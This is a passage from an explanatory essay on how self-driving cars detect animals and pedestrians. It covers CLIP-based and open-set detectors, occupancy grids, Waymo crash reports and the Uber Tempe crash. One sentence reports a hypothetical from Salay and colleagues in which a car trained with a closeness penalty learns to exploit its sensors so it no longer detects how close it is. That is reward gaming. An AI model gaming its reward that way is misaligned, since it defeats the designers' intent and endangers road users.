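Public datasets, however, are a poor guide to the data companies have. The boxes in Waymo's public dataset cover only vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. Yet when one of its robotaxis killed a dog in San Francisco in 2023, Waymo said its system had correctly identified the animal (Guzman, 2023, *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a ‘small dog’*). A company with a large fleet can search its recordings for dogs and label thousands of them. It would have to do the same for deer, geese and escaped horses, and some animals will always be too rare to label this way.

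### Learning the word "dog" from the web

Captions on the web are another source of examples. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million images paired with text. One of its two networks turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a similarity score.

During training, the program takes a batch of images with their captions and scores every image against every caption. If *s*(*i*, *j*) is the similarity between image *i* and caption *j*, the loss for image *i* is

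−ln( e^(*s*(*i*, *i*)/*t*) / the sum over all *j* of e^(*s*(*i*, *j*)/*t*) )

Here *t* is a small number that amplifies differences in similarity. The loss is low when an image matches its own caption much better than it matches the other captions. A similar term matches each caption to its image. After training on millions of dog pictures with captions that mention a dog, the numbers for such pictures end up close to those for the word "dog".

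An open-vocabulary detector applies this to regions of an image. It finds possible objects, turns each region into a list of numbers, and compares that list with the lists for phrases an engineer has typed in. Suppose a region containing a dog has a similarity of 0.28 to "a dog", 0.22 to "a pedestrian" and 0.20 to "an empty road". With *t* at 0.01, the detector gives "a dog" a probability of 99.7 percent. Nobody has to draw a box round a dog for this to work, but the model has been trained on a great many pictures of dogs, so in that sense they are no longer an unseen category.

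The engineer still has to include "a dog" on the list. If the list contained only "a pedestrian" and "an empty road", the same region would get 88 percent for "a pedestrian". While the car is driving, the detector is therefore a closed-set detector, though its list is easy to extend. Adding "an animal" or "an object on the road" covers more cases, but vague phrases tend to match less reliably than specific ones.

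Gu, Lin and colleagues tested the idea in *Open-vocabulary Object Detection via Vision and Language Knowledge Distillation* (2021), using LVIS, a set of everyday photographs with more than 1,200 categories. They removed the labels for the rare categories, which have at most ten training images each, and trained a detector to reproduce CLIP's numbers for image regions. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall, it scored 16.1 on the rare categories, compared with 12.3 for a detector trained with the labels. So for rare objects, learning from web captions worked better than training on a handful of labeled boxes. Both scores are low, though later models do better.

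Dogs also look different in driving footage than in most web pictures, which show a large, well-lit animal near the middle of the frame. A dark dog 60 metres away at night may cover only a few dozen pixels, and pre-training on captions helps the detector much less with a dog like that.

### Reporting that something fills the space

A laser scanner can get a reflection from a dog even if the car's software has no category for dogs. Today's vehicles can feed these readings into an occupancy grid, which divides the space around the car into cells and estimates how likely each is to contain something solid. This approach builds on the hand-written height rules that Stanley and Junior used.

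A standard way to update a cell is to add up evidence. If a single reading implies a probability *p* that the cell is full, the program adds ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) to the cell's running total. A reading with *p* at 0.7 adds 0.85. A cell that starts at even odds has a total of 2.54 after three such readings, or a 93 percent probability of being full.

This works only with enough readings. Suppose the beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically. At 50 metres, neighbouring beams are then about 17 centimetres apart horizontally and 35 centimetres vertically, so a labrador seen from the side reflects about seven of them. At 100 metres it reflects about two, and the software may discard those readings as noise.

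Cars without laser scanners can estimate occupancy from camera images with a neural network. Engineers usually make the training answers from laser readings collected by other cars, so a dog in the recording counts as filled space even if nobody labels it. Many of these networks also try to name what fills each cell, which partly brings back the problem of objects that have no named category. *Occ3D* (2023), a benchmark by Tian, Jiang and colleagues, puts objects outside its 16 named categories into a leftover one. It scores each category by the overlap between predicted and true cells, as a share of all the cells in either. The best camera-based network in the original comparison scored 42 percent for cars, 23 percent for pedestrians and 8 percent for the leftover category. A car could still avoid a misnamed object if the network marked its cells as full, but the category scores don't show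 how often that happened.

The cells in this benchmark are 40 centimetres wide. A terrier lying in the road fills only part of one, and a network could easily merge it with the road surface. Like the height rules, an occupancy grid can't distinguish a terrier from a plastic bag.

### Flagging the unknown

Open-set methods try to extract more from a detector that engineers have already trained. Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026), in *Beyond Known Objects*, start from the observation that a detector's last inner layer may respond strongly to an object even when none of the detector's categories fits. For each possible box, that layer outputs a list of numbers, some positive and some not. Their measure of the response, the negative-aware norm, is

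(sum of the sizes of all the numbers, ignoring signs) / (how many of them are positive)

In both (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 1, −0.5, −0.5), the absolute values add up to 4. The first list has four positive numbers and a norm of 1, while the second has two positive numbers and a norm of 2. The norm is therefore high when a few units respond strongly and most stay inactive, which tends to happen for real objects.

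Zhang and colleagues compared this norm with the detector's ordinary confidence, its highest score for any known category. They measured the distance between the scores for different kinds of region, where 0 means that the two sets of scores coincide. The norm separated unknown objects from background better than confidence did (0.195 versus 0.126), but it was worse at separating known objects from background. It also gave high values to tiny fragments and to boxes along the edge of the image.

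They therefore trained a small classifier to estimate whether a box contains any object, using the norm, the confidence, and the size and position of the box. This object score increased the distance between unknown objects and background to 0.538. A box with high confidence keeps its known category, one with low confidence but a high object score is labelled "unknown", and the rest are treated as background.

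The main test used 890 photographs in which people had marked 1,853 objects outside the detector's 80 categories. By the recall measure that Kim and colleagues used, the new method found 39.2 percent of these unknown objects, compared with 37.6 percent for the best earlier method in the comparison. The methods differed much more in how often they gave unknown objects a known category. The new method did so 308 times, the next best 881 times, and the worst more than 4,000 times.

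The norm accounts for little of the recall. Without it, the classifier still found 37.4 percent of the unknown objects, whereas removing the ordinary confidence reduced recall to 34.7 percent. Training took about a minute, compared with at least 140 hours for the other methods, but it started from a detector that was already trained. It also used a few hundred images in which people had labelled unknown objects as well as known ones, so the method learns from examples of unknown objects, although those in the test were new.

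False alarms are harder to judge because the published results include no precision for unknown objects, which would show how many of the boxes marked "unknown" contained nothing. The only driving evidence is a few example images, in which the method marked road barriers as unknown. Dogs are also among the 80 known categories, which come from COCO, so the result is better evidence about objects outside those categories, such as a fallen ladder, than about dogs.

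Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting What Matters*, drop the names altogether. Their detector combines camera images and laser readings and sorts every object into "harmful" or "harmless", depending on whether it stands in the car's way. To make the labels, they drew a danger zone ahead of the car, as wide as the lane and turned in the direction of steering. Its length in metres is

2 × speed in metres per second + a minimum safe distance

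An object counts as harmful if enough of its base lies inside the zone. The detector receives the speed and steering angle but not the zone, so it has to learn from the labels which objects are harmful.

They trained it on 33,802 moments from CARLA, the simulator used in the animal experiment, with vehicles, pedestrians and fixed objects. They then added 11 kinds of object absent from training, including a barrel, a hay bale, a mailbox and a shopping bag. The detector scored 0.652 for unseen harmful objects and 0.345 for unseen harmless ones, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

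These scores count every box that matched no object as a false alarm about an unseen object. When Taha and colleagues left such boxes out, the scores were 0.714 and 0.725. The detector had therefore often reported empty background as a harmless object, which would seldom make a car brake, and less often as a harmful one. When it confused the two classes, it most often called an object harmful one or two frames too early. At 0.3 seconds per frame, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would brake about four to eight metres early.

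This is encouraging for stationary objects, but none of the 11 was an animal, and the training and test scenes came from the same simulator with the same sensors. The labels also don't depend on how an object is moving, so a dog running towards the road from the pavement is labelled harmless until it enters the zone. A shopping bag in the lane gets the same harmful label as a barrel. The zone may also be too short at high speed, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. With a minimum distance of 5 metres, the zone is 65 metres long at 108 kilometres an hour, but a car that reacts within half a second and slows by 7 metres per second every second needs about 79 metres to stop.

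### Learning the braking itself

An end-to-end network outputs a path or a set of commands, so it doesn't have to identify a dog explicitly. Engineers typically train it on recordings of people driving, and the loss measures how far its path is from the driver's. If the recorded drivers slowed down for dogs, the network can learn to do the same without anyone labelling the dogs.

Training a network to copy drivers can fail when several responses are reasonable. Suppose a dog stands in the middle of a wide road, and half the drivers in the recordings passed 1.5 metres to its left and half the same distance to its right. If the loss is the square of the sideways error, a network that always passes on the left has an average loss of 4.5. One that drives straight at the dog has a loss of 2.25, so training favours it. Designers can avoid this by having the network propose several paths with a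 probability for each, but they still need recordings of people avoiding dogs, or of something similar enough, and such recordings are rare.

Vision-language driving models address this shortage by starting from a network already trained on images and text from the web. Developers hope the model will combine what it learned about dogs from that data with what it learns about driving. Waymo researchers described one such model in *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024). It takes camera images and outputs the car's future path as text. The researchers reported strong results on public benchmarks, but also said that the model could process only a few frames at a time, did not use laser or radar readings, and needed a lot of computing power.

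In 2025 Waymo released WOD-E2E, a test collection of 4,021 short drives through situations that occur in less than 0.03 percent of ordinary driving. People rated possible paths for the next few seconds on a scale of 0 to 10, and a model's score depends on the ratings of the paths closest to its own. The vision-language model in *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) won that year's competition with a score of 7.99. An earlier version scored 8.12 on separate validation drives, nearly as high as the path the human driver took.

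That is good evidence that these models can choose sensible paths in unusual scenes, and it fits the claim by Nebot and Berrio Perez that the largest models cope better with novelty. But an average over many kinds of rare event can hide poor performance on animals. The drives are also recordings, so they don't show how a small error grows when a real car brakes too late and gets closer to the dog.

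### Cats and dogs that robotaxis have hit

Collisions on public roads show whether these systems protect animals in practice. They are much less informative about detection, because a car can detect an animal in time to brake and still hit it.

In the San Francisco collision of May 2023, an unleashed dog ran out from behind a parked vehicle towards the side of a Waymo car travelling at about 23 miles an hour. The safety driver said they could not see it coming. Guzman reports that Waymo reconstructed the event in simulation, compared its system with a model of an always attentive human driver, and concluded that the crash was unavoidable. Waymo was reviewing its own car, but its conclusion is plausible because a car at that speed needs about 13 metres to stop, even if it reacts in half a second and brakes hard.

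Companies have to submit crash reports to NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, and some of Waymo's describe collisions with animals. In Phoenix in August 2024, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-8612* (2024), a dog ran towards the car's path, the car braked heavily, and the dog touched its rear side. In NHTSA's *Report 30270-15002* (2026), a domestic animal ran into the road at a junction in Los Angeles, and the car slowed but hit it with its front right side. Both cars evidently responded to something, but it is unclear from the reports whether they had recognised an animal or only an obstacle.

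Braking for a dog can also be part of a collision with another vehicle. NHTSA's *Report 30270-10837* (2025) describes another car in Los Angeles that began braking when a dog entered the road. The test driver then took over and kept braking. Waymo reported a collision with a passenger car.

A car can also hit a person it has detected, even though people are the category that every driving system recognizes best. On 23 January 2026, a child stepped out from behind a tall SUV in Santa Monica into the path of a Waymo car. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before contact. The child had minor injuries, according to Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger's study of crash reports, *Rise of the machines* (2026). Training a detector on dogs would not shorten a car's braking distance.

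Two collisions in San Francisco in late 2025 got far more attention, and it is unclear what the car detected in either. On 27 October, a Waymo car ran over KitKat, a cat that lived in a shop on 16th Street. The company said that "a nearby cat darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". According to Mission Local (2025), surveillance video contradicted this, showing the cat under the car, near the front right tyre, for about 25 seconds. A woman crouched beside the wheel to coax it out, and the car drove off within seconds of her stepping back. Waymo did not respond to the outlet's request for the car's video.

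Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Mission Local that such cars lack "object permanence". She said a human driver who saw a cat go under the car would know it was still there, but the car has no memory and immediately loses track of it. This is too sweeping, since driving software has combined sensor readings over time at least since Stanley. But an occupancy grid helps with a cat under the car only if the sensors detected it on the way in and the software keeps the cat's cell marked as occupied while it is out of view. Nobody outside Waymo knows whether either happened. A detector could also have identified both the cat and the woman correctly without giving the car a reason to wait, whereas a person might have wondered why she was reaching under the bumper.

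About a month later, a Waymo car hit a small, unleashed dog in the Western Addition neighbourhood. The company confirmed the collision in a statement to KTVU (*Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco*) but didn't say in it whether the car had detected the dog or braked. The city's animal agency had heard that a vet put the dog down but had not confirmed it.

NHTSA's *Report 30270-13270* (2025) appears to describe the same event, since the city, month and hour match. It records a speed of 20 miles an hour and an animal in the car's lane, but it too doesn't mention braking. Waymo's other reports mention braking when it happened, so the omission may mean that the car did not slow down. This is weak evidence, because the narratives are short and Waymo writes them. If the car did not slow down, the detector may have missed the dog or found it too late for braking to matter.

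Another San Francisco case resembles that of the terrier the height rule missed. In October 2024, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-9177* (2024), a car with a recorded speed of 31 miles an hour hit a small dog that was lying in the road, apparently after an earlier vehicle had struck it. Nearly every method described here has difficulty with a low, motionless animal. A different problem arose in Burlingame, where a deer ran into a Waymo car's lane at one in the morning. NHTSA's *Report 30270-15249* (2026) records the car's speed as 48 miles an hour. By the same calculation as before, a car at that speed needs about 44 metres to stop, so it could not stop in time for a deer that appeared 20 metres ahead, even with instant and certain recognition.

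None of these records establishes that a car failed to detect an animal, but only the companies' sensor logs could establish that, and the companies don't publish them.

The official counts are no clearer. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) presents NHTSA's analysis of 1,493 crashes of automated vehicles between July 2021 and June 2025. In 144 of them, a passenger vehicle ran into something other than moving traffic, and 21 of these fell into a single "pedestrian / animal" category. According to Newswav's *Waymo hits dog in San Francisco*, the San Francisco Chronicle counted at least 14 collisions between Waymo cars and animals in the federal data since mid-2021, five of them fatal.

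Those 14 are probably not all of them. NHTSA warns, in the definitions for its *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, that the reports may be incomplete or unverified. Reporting to the states is uneven too. The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, found that Waymo had reported a collision with a raccoon to California's motor vehicle department but not other run-ins with animals. The federal rules changed on 16 June 2025. Teoh and colleagues explain that companies previously had to report any physical contact, but the new thresholds are closer to those for crashes that human drivers report to the police. A small dog may do almost no damage to a car, so a drop in reported collisions after that date would not show that cars had become better at avoiding dogs.

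It is not yet possible to fairly compare how often driverless cars and human drivers hit animals. Teoh and colleagues estimate that, per mile, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer of the crashes that people would normally report to the police, but the study's crash types don't include collisions with animals. San Francisco doesn't count the animals that cars kill each year. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, a spokeswoman for the city's animal agency put the number in the hundreds and said that the agency's cooler held 12 cats that week that drivers had probably hit.

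## In what ways do learned and rule-based systems fail?

An observer can't tell whether a car hit a dog because a written rule excluded the dog or because a trained network gave it a low score. Salay and colleagues took a similar view of failures in general, distinguishing faults, or defects inside a component, from failure modes, the ways the component misbehaves as a result. Some faults occur only in machine learning, such as a poor training set or an unsuitable layout of layers. But they argued that such a fault can only make the component give an incorrect output for some input more often. Most failures of ordinary software also take that form, so engineers can analyse the consequences of both in the same way.

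A single mistake seems to have the same consequences whichever kind of system makes it. If a detector reports an empty lane where there is a dog, the planning code receives the same wrong input whether the detector was learned or written by hand. But engineers have to deal with many errors, and those of a hand-written detector can be easier to predict. Suppose two detectors each miss 10 of the same 100 pedestrians. The hand-written one misses everyone under a metre tall because one of its rules requires a height of at least 1.0 metre. An engineer who finds that rule can predict whom the detector will miss. The learned one misses ten people of various heights, and the engineer has to guess what they have in common. Salay and colleagues also point out that training can produce a different result each time, even from the same examples, so a retrained detector may miss a different ten.

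### Mistakes in written rules

In early 2018, the software in Uber's self-driving test cars contained four mistakes that are common in written rules. We know a lot about it because one of the cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, that March. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

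The simplest mistake is to leave out a case. Uber's program predicted where an object would go by giving it a goal based on its category. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, normally had the goal of following the lane. Pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk had no goal, so the program made no explicit provision for people who cross elsewhere. People at Uber knew that pedestrians did this. The company trained its safety drivers on a closed course to watch for such people, and the drivers told investigators that they routinely met them on the road.

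A programmer can also set a limit at the wrong value. Uber's program could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, although the car could manage about 9 on that road. The program also limited jerk, the rate at which braking increases, to 5 metres per second squared each second. At that rate, the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum. At 45 miles an hour, the car covers about 26 metres in that time and needs about 42 metres in all to stop. Uber later raised the jerk limit to 20, which would cut the stopping distance at that speed to about 32 metres.

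Sensible rules can conflict. Suppose a car may not cross the solid line on its left and must keep 1.5 metres away from any animal. If a dog stands half a metre from the right edge of a lane 3 metres wide, a car 2 metres wide can pass without crossing the line only if it leaves a gap of half a metre or less. The car has to break a rule or stop. If the dog stays put and nobody has decided which rule takes priority, the car may wait indefinitely.

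Uber's Volvos came with their own automatic emergency braking, but the brake module had no rule for what to do if Volvo's system and Uber's sent it commands at the same time. The two systems' radars also used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other. Uber avoided both problems by switching Volvo's system off whenever its own software was driving.

The last mistake is to write a correct program for a wrong specification, as the designers did with the airbag that opened over a pothole. Under Uber's specification, if the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the car was to sound an alarm and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard just to make the collision less severe. The program followed this specification in Tempe, so testing it against the specification would have found no fault.

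This mistake can also happen in training, because people use a loss or a reward to specify what they want. Salay and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a car that is penalized for driving too close to other cars. It might learn to exploit weaknesses in its sensors so that it no longer detects how close it is.

Someone with the code, the specification and enough time can trace each mistake in Uber's rules to a specific line or a missing one. When a learned detector makes a mistake, engineers usually have to infer the cause from experiments.

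### Animals in unfamiliar places

A network may learn to use an object's surroundings as evidence of what the object is. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows this with a commercial image recognition service. The service returned "cow" with a score of 0.99 for a photo of a cow on an alpine pasture, but for a cow on a beach its top five answers included "water", "beach" and "seashore", and no animal.

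They then measured the effect with camera traps, which are fixed outdoor cameras that take pictures when something warm or moving sets them off. They used 57,868 images from 20 places in the American Southwest, with labels for 15 kinds of animal. They trained a network on images from ten of the places and tested it on images taken at the same places on other days, and on images from nine new places in the same region. These are the percentages of animals that the network misnamed:

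| Input to the network | Familiar places | New places |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1 | 41.0 |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.1 | 19.6 |

The network made more than twice as many mistakes at the new places, even though a coyote looks much the same at both sets of places. The mix of species was also similar, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. Cropping out most of the background roughly halves the gap in percentage points, which suggests that the background was part of the problem. It can't have been the only cause, because the error rate for cropped images still more than doubled. The new places also had different lighting and sometimes different cameras, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

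More training images from the same places helped little. Using all the available images instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy on cropped images of animals at new places from 80.6 to 83.4 percent. Beery and colleagues estimate that a network needs about 500 examples of an animal to reach a certain error rate at familiar places and about 10,000 to reach it at new ones. The data points behind that estimate are widely scattered, so the twentyfold difference is only approximate.

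Finding the animals was easier than naming them. A version of Faster R-CNN scored about 77 at familiar places and 71 at new ones, on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall. When the test used the most confident detection from each burst of images, the scores were about 85 at both. This is fairly encouraging for driving, where an animal's location matters more than its species. But this detector was trained on labelled animals, unlike a detector trained only on pedestrians.

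These results are old, and newer networks usually learn from far more varied images. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) reported that accuracy in a new region sometimes fell "catastrophically", partly because of species the network had never seen. They proposed using one general detector to find animals in every region and a classifier trained on a small set of local labels to name them.

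The problem persists. *WildIng* (2026) presents a recognition model meant to cope with changes of region, and still uses the images from the Southwest as a test, along with images from the African savanna. Chakraborty and colleagues compared driving detectors in 2026, and one scored close to zero on an unfamiliar collection of street scenes. That detector used the older Faster R-CNN design, so the largest current driving models may well do better.

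### Small changes and flickering answers

A learned detector can also change its answer when the image has hardly changed. Dalal and Triggs's detector, which multiplied 3,780 measurements by weights and added the results, is simple enough to show why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every weight has a size of 0.01 and a change in the light alters every measurement by 0.02. If the measurements go up and down at random, the effects mostly cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 0.01. If every change pushes the total down, it falls by about 0.76, and the detector then misses a person who had passed the threshold by 0.5.

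A small change in the input can alter the result of both a hand-written rule and a deep network. If a rule sets a minimum height of 1.0 metre, a child of 1.01 metres passes and a child of 0.99 metres fails, but the programmer knows where that threshold is and that only height matters there. A deep network adds up far more numbers, over many layers, so many more combinations of small changes could matter.

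Ordinary changes in a street rarely combine as badly as in the worst case, but a change of posture can be enough to affect detection. The detectors that Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested in 2025, including three versions of the general-purpose model YOLOv12, did worse on people whose legs were parallel, a position everyone passes through while walking. The tests compared different people rather than the same person at two moments, so other differences between them may explain part of this result.

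If small changes push a score back and forth across a threshold, the detector's answer flickers from frame to frame. The camera-trap experiment gives some idea of how often this happens, because the cameras took bursts of up to five images, about a second apart. Beery and colleagues scored each burst twice, first counting it as correct if the network's most confident answer was right, and then if any of its answers was right. For cropped animals at new places, the error rate was 15.8 percent by the first method and 12.1 percent by the second.

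The difference of 3.7 percentage points consists of bursts in which the network named the animal correctly in one image but gave a wrong answer more confidently in another. The difference was 1.5 points at familiar places. The network's answers changed within at least these shares of bursts, and probably more, because the figures leave out bursts in which the most confident answer was right. In one burst, the network called a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose a raccoon, with a score of 0.84. The next image showed only a blurred tail, and the last was empty.

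Frames from a car's camera are much closer together, so less changes from one to the next, but there are many more of them. A programmer can suppress flicker by accepting an answer only if it lasts. Waiting for five matching frames at ten frames per second takes half a second, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 7 metres. Combining the frames is often better than waiting for them to agree, as the improvement in detection scores from about 71 to 85 at new places suggests. Many current driving networks take in several frames at once for this reason. Combining frames helps less when the animal is dark, distant or half hidden in every one, which is when most of the remaining errors in the camera-trap bursts occurred.

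### Children and adults

A detector's overall recall may hide large differences between groups of people. Suppose 95 percent of the pedestrians in a test are adults and 5 percent are children, and the detector misses 10 percent of the adults and 30 percent of the children. It misses 11 percent of pedestrians overall, which is close to the rate for adults alone.

Two studies found that older pedestrian detectors missed children more often than adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) reports this for each of the 24 best-performing methods. Most of these methods also missed women more often than men, but those differences were not statistically significant. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight detectors on four image collections. Miss rates were significantly higher for children in 30 of the 32 combinations, and the average difference was 20.14 percent,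 which appears to mean percentage points.

One explanation is that the training images contain few children. According to the 2019 study, only 18 percent of people in France, where one of the collections comes from, were under 15, and many of them are in school when people take street photographs. Children also run, play and bend down more than adults, so their outlines vary more.

A person's size in the image also affects detection. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, children tended to have smaller bounding boxes, as did the people that all the detectors missed. A 1.1-metre child 30 metres away looks as tall in the image as a 1.7-metre adult 46 metres away. Even a detector that treats all figures of the same apparent size alike will therefore detect the adult from 16 metres further away, which gives a car at 50 kilometres an hour more than a second of extra time. Labelling more children would not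 remove that part of the difference between children and adults, though a sharper camera might.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that newer detectors still miss pedestrians in some postures more often than in others, but they didn't compare ages, so their tests don't show whether the gap for children has narrowed.

Hand-written rules can be even more unequal. The minimum height of 1.0 metre in the earlier example excludes every toddler. But a reviewer can spot that before the car is driven, whereas testers usually discover a learned detector's bias against children only if they record the ages of the people in the test images and compare the results by age.

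### The crash in Tempe

Just before ten at night on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting. One of Uber's modified Volvos was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 45 miles an hour. It was driving itself on its second lap of a test route, with a safety driver at the wheel who was supposed to take over in an emergency. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour and killed her.

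The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, from about 107 metres away. The table follows the NTSB's timeline and shows how the software labelled her and what the program and the driver did.

| Seconds before impact | Learned perception: label | Hand-written logic: predicted path and response | Human supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | | | Driver looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way | |
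| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer round | |
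| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; one-second delay begins | |
| 1 | | | Driver looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alarm, and plan to slow gradually | |
| 0.02 | | | Driver takes the wheel |
| 0.7 after | | | Driver brakes |

The NTSB does not specify which parts of the software Uber had trained. We infer from how such systems usually work that the labels came from learned perception. The rules about goals, past positions and braking are so explicit that people almost certainly wrote them.

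The learned part kept changing its label for Herzberg and never settled on "pedestrian". This did not have to be fatal, since a car should also avoid vehicles, bicycles and unknown objects. But a hand-written rule made every change of label much worse. Whenever the label changed, Uber's program stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, and a program needs at least two positions to work out how fast something is moving. With no history and no goal for her, it treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough, it assumed that she would travel along the next lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. Until the last 1.5 seconds, each prediction therefore placed her outside the car's path, although she was walking towards its lane the whole time.

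A program that had kept her past positions would not have needed the right label to predict her path. If she was walking at 1.4 metres per second, she would have moved 1.4 metres sideways between 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before the impact. By extending that movement over the remaining 4.2 seconds, the program would have predicted another 5.9 metres, which would have put her in front of the car. The geometric rules had the same advantage with the dog, because they didn't depend on naming it.

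The software had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk, which made things worse. Even if it had labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing. It might still have predicted her path from her speed, but only if the label had stayed the same. The NTSB also attributes the failure to label her a pedestrian partly to the lack of a crosswalk. If that is right, the software relied on the surroundings to recognise a person, as the camera-trap network seems to have done with animals, though it is unclear whether this came from training or a written rule.

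With 1.5 seconds left, the program planned to steer round her on the right. By 1.2 seconds, she had moved too far into the lane for that to work. Avoiding her now required harder or more sudden braking than the limits allowed, which the program defined as an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second to allow time for it to check the hazard and look for another path, or for the driver to take over. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The program did not alert the driver when the delay began. When the delay ended, the permitted braking still could not prevent the collision, so the program sounded the alarm and planned to slow down gradually. The car had already slowed from 45 to about 40 miles an hour, but only because it was going to turn right at the next junction.

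The jerk limit may have mattered more than the delay, which attracted a lot of attention. When the program detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had started braking at once within its limits, it would have reached that point at about 35 miles an hour, only 4 less than its actual speed. With the jerk limit of 20 that Uber adopted later, it would have slowed to about 24 miles an hour. These rough figures ignore the slowing for the turn, but they suggest that removing the delay alone would have helped very little.

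The safety driver was the last safeguard. According to the NTSB, she spent 34 percent of the car's driving time on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records show that she had not. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

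The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but it also blamed Uber for relying on her attention without doing enough to maintain it. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. People are poor at watching for rare failures, and they tend to get worse as the system gets better. Salay and colleagues had described this hazard in 2017 and warned that it can cause harm even when the software works as intended. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one. It filmed its drivers but seldom checked the recordings, although its checks over about ten months had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules.

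Volvo's braking system might have saved Herzberg if Uber had left it on. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of her movements, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an obvious interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The same model of Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

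Investigators traced the wrong predictions and the lack of hard braking to particular rules. They found no comparable explanation for why the software labelled a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, beyond observing that identifying objects is difficult.

By December 2018, Uber had changed the rules. The program now kept an object's past positions when its label changed, allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and braked in an emergency without the delay, even when braking could only soften the impact. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber had planned some of these changes before the crash. In Uber's own simulation, software from September 2018 recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. That version had both better labels and better rules, so the simulation doesn't show whether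 either improvement would have been enough on its own.

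## Can the behaviour of each be predicted, tested and repaired?

Uber could list the rules it changed after the Tempe crash, but nobody can list in the same way what a detector learns from retraining. Determinism doesn't separate conventional software from learned software, though people sometimes explain this kind of difference by saying that only conventional software is deterministic.

### Deterministic but hard to predict

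A program is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input. A trained network with frozen parameters is deterministic because, for a given input, it multiplies and adds the same numbers in the same way every time. For a dog with a ratio of 0.8 and a speed of 2.0 metres per second, the small two-measurement detector's first widest-gap rule always gives 3.20. The answers in the camera-trap bursts changed because the picture changed, not because the network was random.

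One minor exception is that a detector's score can vary slightly between runs. Computers round their results, so the order of a sum can matter. In a common number format with about seven digits of precision, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the computer adds first and 1 if it subtracts first. Graphics processors split long sums among many small units, which may finish in a different order each time. The variation changes the detector's answer only if the score is almost exactly at the threshold. Hand-written programs that run on several processors have similar problems with timing.

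A program is predictable if somebody can work out what it will do with a new input before running it. Even a very short hand-written program can be hard to predict. One such program takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. It takes 10 steps from 26 and 111 steps from 27. Mathematicians have spent decades trying to prove that it stops for every starting number.

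Large programs surprise their authors mainly because their parts interact. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight in June 1996. The inquiry board traced the failure to a routine that engineers had kept from Ariane 4. The routine stored a number related to sideways speed in a format that could not hold values above 32,767. That was enough for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 flew a different path, and the number exceeded the limit. The backup computer ran the same deterministic program on similar readings, so it failed in the same way.

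Anyone on the project could have read that routine, but they would also have had to think of comparing it with the new flight path. A driving program with only 30 rules, each of which may or may not apply, has about a billion possible combinations, too many for its programmers to consider.

### Reading, inspecting and proving

An engineer predicts what a hand-written detector will do by reading its code and comparing it with the specification. For a simple rule such as a minimum height, the engineer can predict the result for every object this way.

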